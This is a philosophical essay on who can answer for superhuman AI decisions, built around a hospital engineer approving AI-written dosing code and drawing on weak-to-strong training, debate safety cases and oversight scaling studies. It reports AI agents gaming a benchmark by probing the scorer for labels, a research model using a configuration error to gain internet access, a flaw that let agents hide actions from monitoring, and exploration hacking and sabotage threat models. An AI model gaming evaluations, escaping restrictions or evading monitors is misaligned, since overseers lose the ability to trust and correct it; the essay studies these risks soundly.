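In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of navigation on a United States Navy ship, Edwin Hutchins described in detail how a group thinks together. Near land, some sailors take bearings on landmarks, another writes them down, and another draws them as lines on a chart to find the ship's position. Once, the ship lost power and its main compass failed, so the crew had to correct each bearing by hand. After several dozen bearings, they had settled into an efficient way of sharing the arithmetic that nobody had designed.

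If understanding consists of abilities, there is no obvious reason why a group can't have them. Avigad deliberately describes mathematical abilities in a way that could apply to a student, a computer program or a whole community of mathematicians. A group then understands something if it can explain it and deal with new cases. Hutchins's crew could adapt because they talked to each other all the time. If the 400 reviewers can talk like that, the one who read the timer may hear from the one who read the dose lookup, and they may discover the delay. If they work in isolation and only send in verdicts, the group can't answer any question that involves more than one piece. Each reviewer understands a piece, but I see no good sense in which the group understands the change.

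Even a group that understands would not meet the tracing condition as it stands, because the condition requires at least one individual who does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could perhaps change it so that a group can meet it. But they want tracing to identify particular people who are able and motivated to prevent an accident, not just somebody to blame after one, and isolated reviewers can't prevent a harm that none of them can foresee.

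Their condition does not require one person to understand every part. They discuss a pilot whose aircraft has a system that steers it away from collisions. He relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for nearly everything inside it. His duty is to check, or have others check, that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to in the air, and its designers have a duty to make that check possible. The hospital could give the engineer a similar role. The reviewers would check the pieces, and she would study how the pieces work together and question the reviewers about anything she couldn't explain. She might then be in a position to understand the change without having read most of it, provided the reviewers can answer by tomorrow evening.

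### Predicting what the system would do instead

The engineer needs some way to find out whether she has reached this point. A simple test is to change a stated fact and ask her what the system would decide then. She answers before anyone runs it, and her colleagues compare her answer with what actually happens. The questions should cover different kinds of facts:

| Changed fact | What she needs to know | How to find the answer |
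|---|---|---|
| The patient's kidneys work poorly | How one function adjusts the dose | Run the code on a test patient |
| The pharmacist lowers a limit at noon, and a ward orders the drug at three | How the copy, the timer and the lookup work together | Run the code on a test network |
| The hospital's network never fails | Why the AI chose local copies | Give the AI the same task with this fact changed |

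A reviewer who has checked each piece separately should get the kidney question right. She may well get the question about the new limit wrong, even though she has read every line relevant to it. She can't answer the question about the network from the code alone.

If 12 of 20 changed facts make no difference to the decision, a reviewer who always predicts that the decision will stay the same will score 60 percent, so the test should include plenty of facts that do make a difference. She should also have to explain her predictions. Otherwise she could pass by working through the code by hand, like the observer who follows every domino, or by remembering what the software did with similar patients. Since an AI may produce a different program each time it gets the same task, her colleagues would have to run the changed task several times and see how often it chooses local copies.

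The test also depends on asking the right questions, and for a superhuman change, people may not know which facts to ask about. A high score is therefore evidence of understanding but can't define it. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, suggests another sign of understanding why something is so, which is being able to use the explanation to form sensible intentions in a wide range of conditions. If the engineer understands the delay, she will tell the wards to refresh their tables by hand whenever the pharmacist makes an urgent change.

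People can pass this test without checking every step. A mechanic can predict what a worn part will do to an engine without examining every bolt. An engineer who knows the software's design and has studied its important connections might do better than someone who has read all forty thousand lines in order.

She could also do well on the questions about the code and badly on those about the AI. She would then understand what she is approving, which is what code review usually requires. But if the system in clause (a) includes the AI that wrote the code, she would still not know what it tends to sacrifice in a trade-off, and the next change it sends her may involve a different one.

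## Can a weaker supervisor train a stronger model it does not understand?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker model's flawed answers becomes more accurate than the weaker model. If this also works when people supply the answers, they could train a superhuman system without being able to do its task or check its work. Debate, critiques and decomposition give a person something to examine, but in this approach she only answers questions as well as she can and hopes the model learns what she intended instead of copying her mistakes.

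Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the person:

1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples and got some of them wrong.
3. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. For comparison, they trained the larger model on correct answers. They called its score the strong ceiling.

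They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60 percent of the questions right, the student 80 percent and the ceiling model 90 percent, the student has recovered 20 of the 30 points, for a score of about 0.67. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. A student with a good score can still make many errors. In this example, it makes twice as many as the ceiling model.

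Calculating this number requires correct answers, both to train the ceiling model and to score all three, so nobody can do it for superhuman decisions.

### The first results

The students came from the GPT-4 family, and the weakest supervisors were roughly as capable as GPT-2. Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
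|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Training a series of models, each a little larger than the last |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences |

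Burns and colleagues improved results on language tasks by adding a confidence term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The term reduced the loss when the student was confident in its own answer, even if the label disagreed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It made results slightly worse for smaller students, and no single method worked on every task.

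The weak result on the third task, reward modelling, matters most for oversight, because later training with a poor reward model reinforces the wrong behaviour.

### Pointing to a concept the student already has

Burns and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that the student doesn't need to learn the task from its supervisor. A model that can write complicated code has probably learned something about whether code does what its user asked for. The supervisor's labels only have to indicate that the trainers want this knowledge, out of everything the model represents.

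Whether a stronger model can learn the right rule from flawed labels depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose people label dosing software as safe or unsafe and get 20 percent wrong at random. No simple rule predicts their mistakes, so the easiest pattern for the model to learn is probably the true one. Now suppose they always mark code as safe when its only fault is an outdated table of dose limits, and label everything else correctly. The rule "unsafe, unless the only fault is an outdated table" fits every label, and a model that learns this rule will repeat its supervisors' mistake.

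Burns and colleagues found some direct evidence that weak labels can point to the right concept. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on correct answers to several language tasks. Its accuracy was 72 percent on the original model and 78 percent after the model had trained on weak labels. Retraining the whole model on correct answers gave 82 percent. Training on the flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to find inside the model.

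The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they repeated some errors. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks than training to the end, but finding that moment requires correct answers. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

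### People are not small language models

Burns and colleagues admit two ways in which their experiments differ from people supervising superhuman AI. Both could make the results look too good.

A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at imitating GPT-2. A future student model might therefore find it easy to learn to predict what a reviewer would say about a piece of code, when its trainers want it to learn to judge whether the code is safe.

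The other is that GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included questions much like those in the tests. That writing contained examples of people performing at the level the researchers wanted from the model. No text contains examples of superhuman performance, so a model might learn it in some other way, and its trainers might find it harder to draw out. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a stronger image model that had never been trained on classification labels. The stronger model still did much better than AlexNet, but recognising objects in photographs is not a superhuman task.

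### When the student improves on its teacher

Theorists have since proved when such gains occur in simple models. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. In the simplest version of their result, the student filters out the part it can't represent, so its average squared error is the error it would have with correct labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent.

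For example, suppose the supervisor's average squared error is 5, of which 4 comes from one kind of mistake and 1 from another, and the student's error would be 2 even with correct labels. If the student can represent only the second kind of mistake, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the supervisor's. If it can represent only the first kind, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher. The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases, so a trainer can't tell from its accuracy alone whether it will be a good teacher.

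A very capable student can presumably represent nearly all of its supervisor's mistakes, but a limited supply of labels may keep it from learning them. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a teacher and student that are the same kind of linear model, trained by the same rule. They prove that the student can outperform the teacher, but only if the number of labels falls within certain ranges. The student learns too little from too few labels and picks up the teacher's errors from too many. They cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which language models also lost their advantage when trained on too many of a teacher's answers.

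Zeinalpour and Najafi find conditions under which extra labels help when the student has more features than the teacher, so there is no universal limit. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds a similar danger in small neural networks, even when data is plentiful. The student corrects some of the teacher's labels early in training, but longer training can undo the improvement.

The student's pre-training can also help. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that a student can learn a task's easy features from its teacher and rely on its pre-training for harder features that the teacher can't capture. This resembles Burns and colleagues' idea that labels only point to what the student already represents.

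### Teachers and students that make the same mistakes

A student model gains less from a teacher whose mistakes resemble its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 teacher-student pairs on 15 language tasks and measured how much each pair's answers agreed beyond what their accuracy would predict. Greater similarity went with smaller gains (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in the accuracy gap between teacher and student, but after controlling for that gap it was still −0.35 and statistically significant. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) derives the same relationship in a mathematical model.

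In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the supervisors averaged 79.2 percent accuracy, the students they trained 82.5 percent, and the ceiling models, which were trained on correct answers, 86.3 percent. The students therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the supervisors and the ceiling models. On questions the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the student was right 71.9 percent of the time, and it must have drawn on its own knowledge to answer them. The student was also right on 42.2 percent of the questions the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, so it had learned some things from the supervisor that the ceiling model had not learned from correct answers.

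This is probably bad news for human supervisors, because language models learn from human writing and may share many human mistakes. A reviewer who overlooks outdated dose tables could be teaching a model that learned to overlook them from programmers like her. (Models may also share mistakes with each other, which matters when one AI oversees another.)

### Nobody can see the gain without correct answers

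A trainer with only weak labels can't in general tell whether her student has improved on them. Li and Cai prove this by constructing two situations with identical inputs, supervisors' labels and students' predictions, but different correct answers. Training a student on the first supervisor's labels lowers the average squared error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other. More unlabelled data can't help, because the two situations would still look the same.

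A modest number of correct answers can show whether training helped. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 750 were enough to keep the chance of any wrong verdict to 10 percent, depending on the number of supervisors and how similar the questions about them were. Their proofs cover linear students and squared error, and all their data is artificial, so the numbers may be quite different for large language models. But the basic difficulty should remain, because the same labels and predictions can be good or bad depending on what the right answers are.

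Some newer methods get around the problem by adding an automatic check. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) train the student using a program that verifies its answers. They strengthen some of the student's updates based on how the weak teacher changed during its own training, so the student learns faster without being trained to match the teacher. *Allspark* (2026) describes several other recent methods that transfer what a weak model learned from training but not the rest of its behaviour. But Park and colleagues' method relies on the verifier to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the hospital had such a program for dosing software, the engineer could run it on the forty thousand lines herself.

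### AI agents improve the method

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, work on weak-to-strong training with the goal of raising the performance gap recovered. The supervisor and student were two small open models, and the task was again to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

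The comparison favours the agents somewhat, since they spent a combined 800 hours and could invent new methods. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. A fairer test is whether the methods work on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was only half a point, which could be chance.

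One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.75, shows how unreliable labels can still indicate a concept. It measures how well each weak label fits the way the strong model already groups the examples, discards the worst-fitting half and trains on the rest.

The agents also cheated. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn the correct labels. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified the entries, which was possible because people could still follow what the agents had done. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce methods that are hard to verify. People might then not understand the student or how it was trained.

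### Tracking without tracing

Suppose the company that makes the hospital's coding AI uses weak-to-strong training to build a safety checker. Several hundred reviewers label short pieces of medical software, with some mistakes, and a strong model learns from their labels. The engineer then gives the checker all forty thousand lines of code, and it returns only the word "safe".

If the training worked, the checker may respond to the reviewers' reasons better than they could themselves. It would have rejected the change if the code had ignored a stricter limit for children, even if the fault was too well hidden for any reviewer to find. The tracking condition requires this behaviour. The checker can still occasionally make mistakes, so somebody may still have to answer for a wrong dose.

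Showing that the checker tracks these reasons is much harder. A second checker might have learned to predict what a reviewer would call safe. Both give the same verdict when reviewers are right, but reviewers' mistaken labels make the second checker look more accurate. The company can tell the two apart only with cases that reviewers get wrong and somebody else gets right. It might therefore have a checker that responds to the right reasons but be unable to show that it does, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for this responsiveness to be demonstrable.

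The tracing condition is harder to meet, because it requires a person who understands what the system can do, or is in a position to. The reviewers know which labels they gave, but not what the model learned from them. The company's researchers know how they trained it and how well similar training did on tasks with known answers. That training closed between about 10 percent of the gap and nearly all of it, and Burns and colleagues could not explain why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks. They accept that good benchmark scores would not be enough to justify trust when the stakes are high. The engineer knows the least, because she has seen only the verdict.

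The people closest to the training also have little reason to see themselves as answerable. A reviewer who labelled a few hundred snippets last year would be surprised to hear from the family of a patient at this hospital. The engineer would not be, but she can't say what the checker misses. So weak-to-strong training could produce a system that behaves as people have reason to want and still leave a responsibility gap when it fails.

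### Can a teacher answer for a pupil who surpasses her?

Teachers often train people who become better than they are, and nobody concludes that these pupils are out of control. Suppose a surgeon trains a younger colleague who, years later, performs an operation her teacher could never have done. She makes a careless mistake, and the patient dies. The teacher may have to answer for teaching a bad technique, or for certifying her despite having reason to doubt her. But the family will want an answer mainly from the younger surgeon, who understood what she was doing and can explain it.

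The example works because the pupil can be responsible for herself. If the safety checker can't be responsible for itself, its trainers answer for the training and nobody answers for the rest of what it does. The surgeon also knew her pupil better than the reviewers, who only supplied labels, know their model. She watched the pupil operate, asked her why she made each choice, and could ask better surgeons for their opinion.

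A sniffer dog is a harder case for anyone who thinks the gap is unavoidable. The handler can't smell the explosives her dog detects or explain how it detects them, and nobody would hold the dog responsible. Yet it seems fair to ask her to answer for the dog's work. If she takes it to an airport knowing that it misses one sample in three, she is to blame for the explosives it misses.

A handler can answer for her sniffer dog because she has learned what it can do. She tests it on samples hidden in known places to find out how often it misses them, which smells distract it and when it gets tired. When the dog picks out a suitcase, security staff can open it to check. She doesn't need to match the dog's sense of smell because she can get the right answer another way. This meets the demand that she understand the system's capabilities, even though she doesn't understand how the dog reaches any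 particular decision.

The company could learn how reliable the safety checker is by planting known faults in code, just as the dog's trainers hide samples. But such tests cover only faults that people can recognise, and a superhuman checker is most valuable for faults that no reviewer would find. Reviewers also can't confirm the checker's verdict on those faults directly, as a dog's handler can by opening a suitcase. If the checker misses a fault that reviewers can't find, the hospital may not find out until a patient gets the wrong dose.

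## Can a person answer for the oversight procedure instead of for each decision?

The handler of a sniffer dog answers for how she tested it and where she uses it, but not for how it reaches each verdict. The hospital could give its engineer a similar role. Suppose she gets six months before the next change arrives to study an oversight protocol in which one AI writes code, another argues against it and a judge decides. If she validates the protocol, the hospital will install every change that passes without asking her to approve each one. If a patient gets the wrong dose two years later, her responsibility would trace back to the validation, as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to his decision to drink.

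This would give her enough time to do her job properly, because the protocol's rules might fill only a few pages and stay the same from one change to the next, while each change brings thousands of new lines. It is less clear whether she could learn enough about the protocol in six months, or in any amount of time, to be responsible for what happens to that patient.

### The pilot's check before take-off

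Clause (a) of the tracing condition supports the proposal because it requires someone to understand what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and doesn't mention individual decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also reject the view of Peter Asaro and others that a person must decide on each attack by an autonomous weapon shortly before it happens. They think someone can control an outcome from far away and long in advance.

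A pilot has a duty to check before a flight that his aircraft will let him do what he ought to do. Van den Hoven calls this meta-task responsibility and thinks that users of other systems have it too. In a split-second emergency, nobody has time to work out whether the collision avoidance system is right. Pilots normally defer to it, though they may overrule it in some cases, such as when the other plane's pilot has obviously overruled his own system. If the pilot could have checked the system before the flight but didn't, and it then leaves him unable to avoid a collision, he may be responsible because he skipped the check. If he did check it, responsibility may lie with inspectors or designers who neglected their own duties.

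On the evening a change is due, the engineer is in much the same position as the pilot in an emergency, because she had to do any useful work beforehand.

Roorda, another writer on autonomous weapons, suggests that following a proper procedure is enough, because commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use a weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and those who use it elsewhere are clearly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that such rules help settle who is responsible for what. But a commander can follow every rule without understanding what the weapon can do, and people who depend on computers for decisions may feel less responsible for the results. Similarly, the engineer's signature on a validation report would show that she completed the procedure, but not that she understood the protocol.

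European law also partly supports the proposal. Once the human oversight duties in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act take effect, providers will have to design high-risk systems so that overseers can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", which is close to clause (a). However, overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly and to disregard or override it in any particular situation. Validating a system once and never looking at its decisions again would therefore not satisfy Article 14.

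### Trust without transparency

If the engineer accepts verdicts without following the arguments, she needs some account of why this is justified. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) contrasts two such accounts. The more common view, which he calls transparency, is that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output only if somebody has shown how the algorithm produced it. His own view, computational reliabilism, is that the person is justified if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. The evidence for reliability comes from outside the algorithm and includes how people specified, coded and maintained it, how well it performs, and whether scientists in the field accept its methods. People trust microscopes on similar grounds, because the laws of optics guide their construction, users know what to look for, and other scientists can reject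 a bad observation.

A good score is not enough to justify relying on an oversight procedure. Durán discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It was right about 95 percent of the time on more than 1,850 identity photographs. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing that a man is a criminal on the basis of his face alone, however accurate the network is. He adds that researchers can produce high accuracy by choosing convenient data and adjusting the settings. The engineer's protocol could have a similar defect. If her programmers plant faults mainly in long pieces of code, a judge that flags long code as faulty will score well.

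In an earlier paper on computer simulations, Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, name four sources of reliability:

- verification and validation, which check that a program implements its model correctly and that its results match the world;
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that several different models share;
- a history of successes and failures;
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

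Evidence that an oversight procedure works is weaker when the AI's decisions are superhuman. Nobody has the right answers to compare the verdicts with, and no expert can do the task. Several AI models may agree because they make the same mistakes. A history of successes means little if nobody would have noticed the failures.

Any theory that bases justification on reliable processes also faces a difficulty that Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in 1998 and called the generality problem. The process behind a single verdict belongs to many kinds, and these can differ in reliability. Suppose the protocol is right 99.9 percent of the time on hospital software, 99 percent on dosing software and 80 percent on dosing software for premature babies. If the change affects premature babies, the lowest figure is surely the one that matters to their parents. But the engineer probably has very few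 tests on such software, and she may not have thought to look at them separately.

The evidence for reliability also has to be reliable. Traditional reliabilists say that a person can be justified without knowing that her method is reliable. Durán and Formanek think scientists also need reasons to trust each source, but they admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. For ordinary software, it usually ends with something that people can check for themselves. The engineer, however, might trust the protocol because of the tests, the tests because of the planted faults, and the planted faults because of an AI's assurance that they are realistic.

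### A safety case, claim by claim

In industries such as nuclear power, people who vouch for a dangerous system write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would look like for an AI trained by debate, and gives a fairly concrete idea of what the engineer would have to establish.

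In their example, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for research on AI, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for instance by faking results. The agent runs in a datacentre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, it works for perhaps twelve hours, which replaces one or two weeks of human work, and it sends back a paper. They then reset the datacentre. The company has to defend four claims:

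1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. Errors at this rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

For claim 1, the company can show that further training no longer improves the agent's results. But the agent might have stopped improving because it avoids certain strategies, such as using a strong counterargument that it is hiding from people. Researchers call this exploration hacking. One possible test is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's rewards hardly fall, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule it out robustly, which they call a major gap.

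Claim 2 is hard to support because the company can't compare the agent's answers with the right ones. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has judges assess every branch. This process would take far too much work to run. The company has to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and then argue that the process is nearly always right.

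That second argument could fail in several ways. Judges may share a bias. Some truths may be hard to defend step by step because people know them only from long experience. An AI might also use a word in two senses. At the hospital, it could argue in one branch that "the dose" is below 10 milligrams, meaning a single dose, and rely on this in another branch where "the dose" means the daily total. A judge who sees only one branch would not notice. Trial debates with known answers could reveal some of these problems. The argument from Buhl and colleagues also depends on small errors in the parts not changing the conclusion, and they leave blank the space for evidence of this.

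To support claim 3, the company keeps judging the agent's answers and actions by debate and regularly retrains it. To support claim 4, it estimates how many bad actions a successful sabotage would take and calculates how likely the agent is to take that many before the next reset. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as it could. A separate copy of the model also debates the finished paper several times, and the researchers use the paper only if it passes every time.

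Buhl and colleagues say that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". It also works only where stakes are low, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage before the next round of retraining, and they exclude questions that involve value judgments. The hospital's case meets neither condition. One wrong verdict can introduce a fault that affects every order until somebody notices, and a single tenfold overdose can kill. The right dose for a frail patient is also partly a value judgment.

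The hospital could reduce the risk by running the new code beside the old for a month, giving patients the old code's doses, and having a pharmacist look at every order where the two disagree. This would catch the confusion of pounds with kilograms before anyone got hurt. But if the new code is better than anything people could write, it will often disagree with the old code for good reasons, and the pharmacist may not be able to tell which disagreements those are.

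*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI researchers for departing significantly from the safety case methods they meant to borrow. In established industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to think about hazards and how to reduce them, whereas AI researchers mostly write one after development to justify deployment. The criticism suggests that the engineer would do better to start by listing the ways a patient might come to harm, such as a mix-up of units or a late update, and asking which part of the protocol would catch each one. That would probably teach her more about the protocol than a single overall error rate.

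AI companies have started to use safety cases. OpenAI has introduced them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI also trains its most advanced models without live internet access, much as Buhl and colleagues assume, but in September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1.

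Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. A person who validates an oversight protocol therefore has to check network settings and monitoring software as well as the rules of debate, and check them again whenever they change.

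### Thirty thousand trials

Suppose the engineer wants to show by testing that the protocol installs a harmful change in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its verdicts. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of passing n independent tests without an error would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at n = 29,956. She needs about 30,000 tests without an error to exclude a higher rate with 95 percent confidence. If the protocol makes one error, she needs about 47,000 tests in total.

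A strict limit on failures is reasonable for something that can kill people. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites American safety limits of one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight and one damaged core per 10,000 years of running a nuclear reactor. Engineers calculate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and other parts, and from their knowledge of how the parts work together, so they don't have to test it for 30,000 years to show that it meets the limit. They have no comparable list of parts for a large AI model, so they have to rely much more on testing the whole system.

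Each test also needs a known answer. If a team needs two weeks of reading to know whether a change is sound, checking 30,000 changes would take more than a thousand years.

Planting faults deliberately reduces the number of tests needed. If the hospital knows that at most a tenth of changes are faulty, the protocol can let through 1 in 1,000 of the faulty ones and still meet the target. Catching about 3,000 planted faults without a miss is enough to show this, but the tests have to be independent. If programmers make the 3,000 faults by varying 60 ideas, the protocol may catch or miss all the variants of an idea together. In that case the hospital has closer to 60 tests than 3,000, and 60 tests without a miss rule out only miss rates above about 5 percent.

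None of these tests would use superhuman changes, so the engineer would have to assume, as with sandwiching, that results on tasks experts can do carry over to tasks they can't. An AI might also behave better when it recognises a test. A proof checker needs far less testing of this kind, because people can read its code.

### A stronger AI and the same overseer

Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how well oversight works as the AI becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to maintain oversight and an attacker tries to defeat it. They rated the models with Elo, a chess rating system in which a player 400 points behind her opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. They then fitted a line relating the models' skill at a game to their general ability, which they measured by Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where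 people compare chatbots' answers.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a harmful feature hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played crisis | 9.4% |

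These estimates already assume the best number of oversight stages. In each stage, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage, and every stage has to succeed. Debate's 51.7 percent is hardly better than guessing. As the gap grows, debate levels off at about 50 percent and the other rates fall further.

The backdoor game most resembles the engineer's task. The attacker had to alter a program so that it still passed its original tests but failed on an input the attacker chose. More capable models won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot, and people would often have found them obvious. Even the strongest attackers did not do significantly better than 50 percent against the weakest guards, so the 10 percent figure probably depends heavily on extending the fitted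 lines. However, real attacks can spread over many files, which would make them harder to find than the ones in the game.

The results for debate were more encouraging than they appear in the table. More capable judges did better on most of the question sets, while more capable debaters generally gained no advantage over the judge. An AI that specialises in judging might therefore keep up with more persuasive debaters. But Engels and colleagues assumed that the two debaters really oppose each other, and told models to be deceptive instead of studying models that had learned deception in training.

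The exact percentages are doubtful, but the general trend matters for validation. The engineer's tests apply to a particular coding AI, reviewer and judge. If the AI company replaces the coding AI with a stronger version, the gap changes and her evidence is out of date, even though the protocol's rules are the same. The risk also accumulates with each upgrade. If each one has a 10 percent chance of defeating oversight, a formula from Engels and colleagues gives a less than even chance that oversight holds through the first seven.

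### An error in the theorem

A mathematical proof that the protocol works could replace some of this testing. Buhl and colleagues planned to use one for prover-estimator debate. But the main theorem in the first preprint, from June 2025, later needed correcting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the error in a footnote to the revised version.

The error was in the definition of stability, the requirement that small doubts about the parts of an argument don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose two tests support a dosing change and each has a 95 percent chance of being sound. These are marginal probabilities, because each assumes nothing about the other test. If both tests use the same simulated patient, learning that one is unsound might lower the other's chance to 20 percent, which is a conditional probability. The first definition used conditional probabilities, and the corrected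 one limits changes in the marginal ones. Three computer scientists found and fixed the mistake and are now among the paper's authors.

An engineer who relied on this theorem to validate the protocol in the summer of 2025 would have had less reason to trust the protocol than she thought. The protocol might have worked just as well, and it would be unfair to blame her for missing an error that the people who published the theorem had also missed. But if she was still citing the old theorem at the end of 2026, she would be open to criticism, because anyone responsible for the protocol should have been following research on it.

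Validation therefore has to be ongoing. If the engineer leaves the hospital after a year, someone else has to take over, because the tracing condition is meant to ensure that there are people able and motivated to prevent harm. A successor who receives only the signed report may know that the protocol passed its tests but not which faults the tests left out.

### What a validator has to foresee

Tracing is open to objection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote Manuel Vargas's remark that nearly everyone who writes about free will relies on it, but the remark comes from *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), where Vargas argued that tracing often doesn't work. In one of his examples, a teenager named Jeff decides to become a jerk because jerks seem to be popular, and he succeeds. Years later, as a manager, he has to lay off some employees and does it rudely and without any feeling for them.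 We blame him for this, but as a teenager he could hardly have foreseen that he would one day lay people off. If tracing requires that he could have foreseen this when he chose to become a jerk, his responsibility for how he treated the employees can't be traced back to that choice.

John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Jeff only had to be able to foresee that he would treat people badly if he became a jerk. He didn't have to foresee the layoffs. Matt King has argued that we can do without tracing. On his approach, the drunk driver is to blame because driving drunk is reckless, so we don't need to trace the crash back to control the driver had earlier.

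Fischer and Tognazzini's reply works well for Jeff, but like clause (a), it leaves open how specific the knowledge has to be. Almost anyone can foresee that a patient might one day get a wrong dose, but nobody could have foreseen this particular fault. King's approach raises a similar question even though it doesn't require foresight of the outcome, because we need to know which risks she should have recognised to judge whether validating the protocol was reckless.

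A sensible requirement between these extremes is that the engineer should know which kinds of fault the protocol tends to miss, roughly how often it misses them, whom they could hurt and how badly, and when her evidence stops applying. With this knowledge, we can say more about some wrong doses than others.

Suppose her tests included no mix-ups of units, although programmers know that these are common. She could have foreseen that such a fault might get through, so she is responsible for the wrong dose because her validation was incomplete. The case against her is stronger if her tests did show that the protocol misses such mix-ups and she validated it without adding another safeguard. If a manager later uses the protocol for software she had expressly excluded, most of the responsibility moves to the manager.

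Now suppose her tests were thorough, the hospital had good reason to accept an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and this fault was one of the expected errors. She foresaw an error like it and can defend accepting the risk, so she may have done nothing wrong. Responsibility for the decision still traces back to her, but she isn't to blame for it, and she may be unable to explain why the protocol failed in this case.

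The most difficult faults are of a kind nobody has thought of, and both AIs and the judge miss them. The engineer can't foresee these faults, but she can know that her tests cover only faults people recognise and that the hospital plans to use the protocol beyond what she tested. Similarly, a driver going too fast for her headlights can't foresee the deer, but she can foresee that she won't be able to stop for anything that appears on the road, and she is responsible if she hits the deer.

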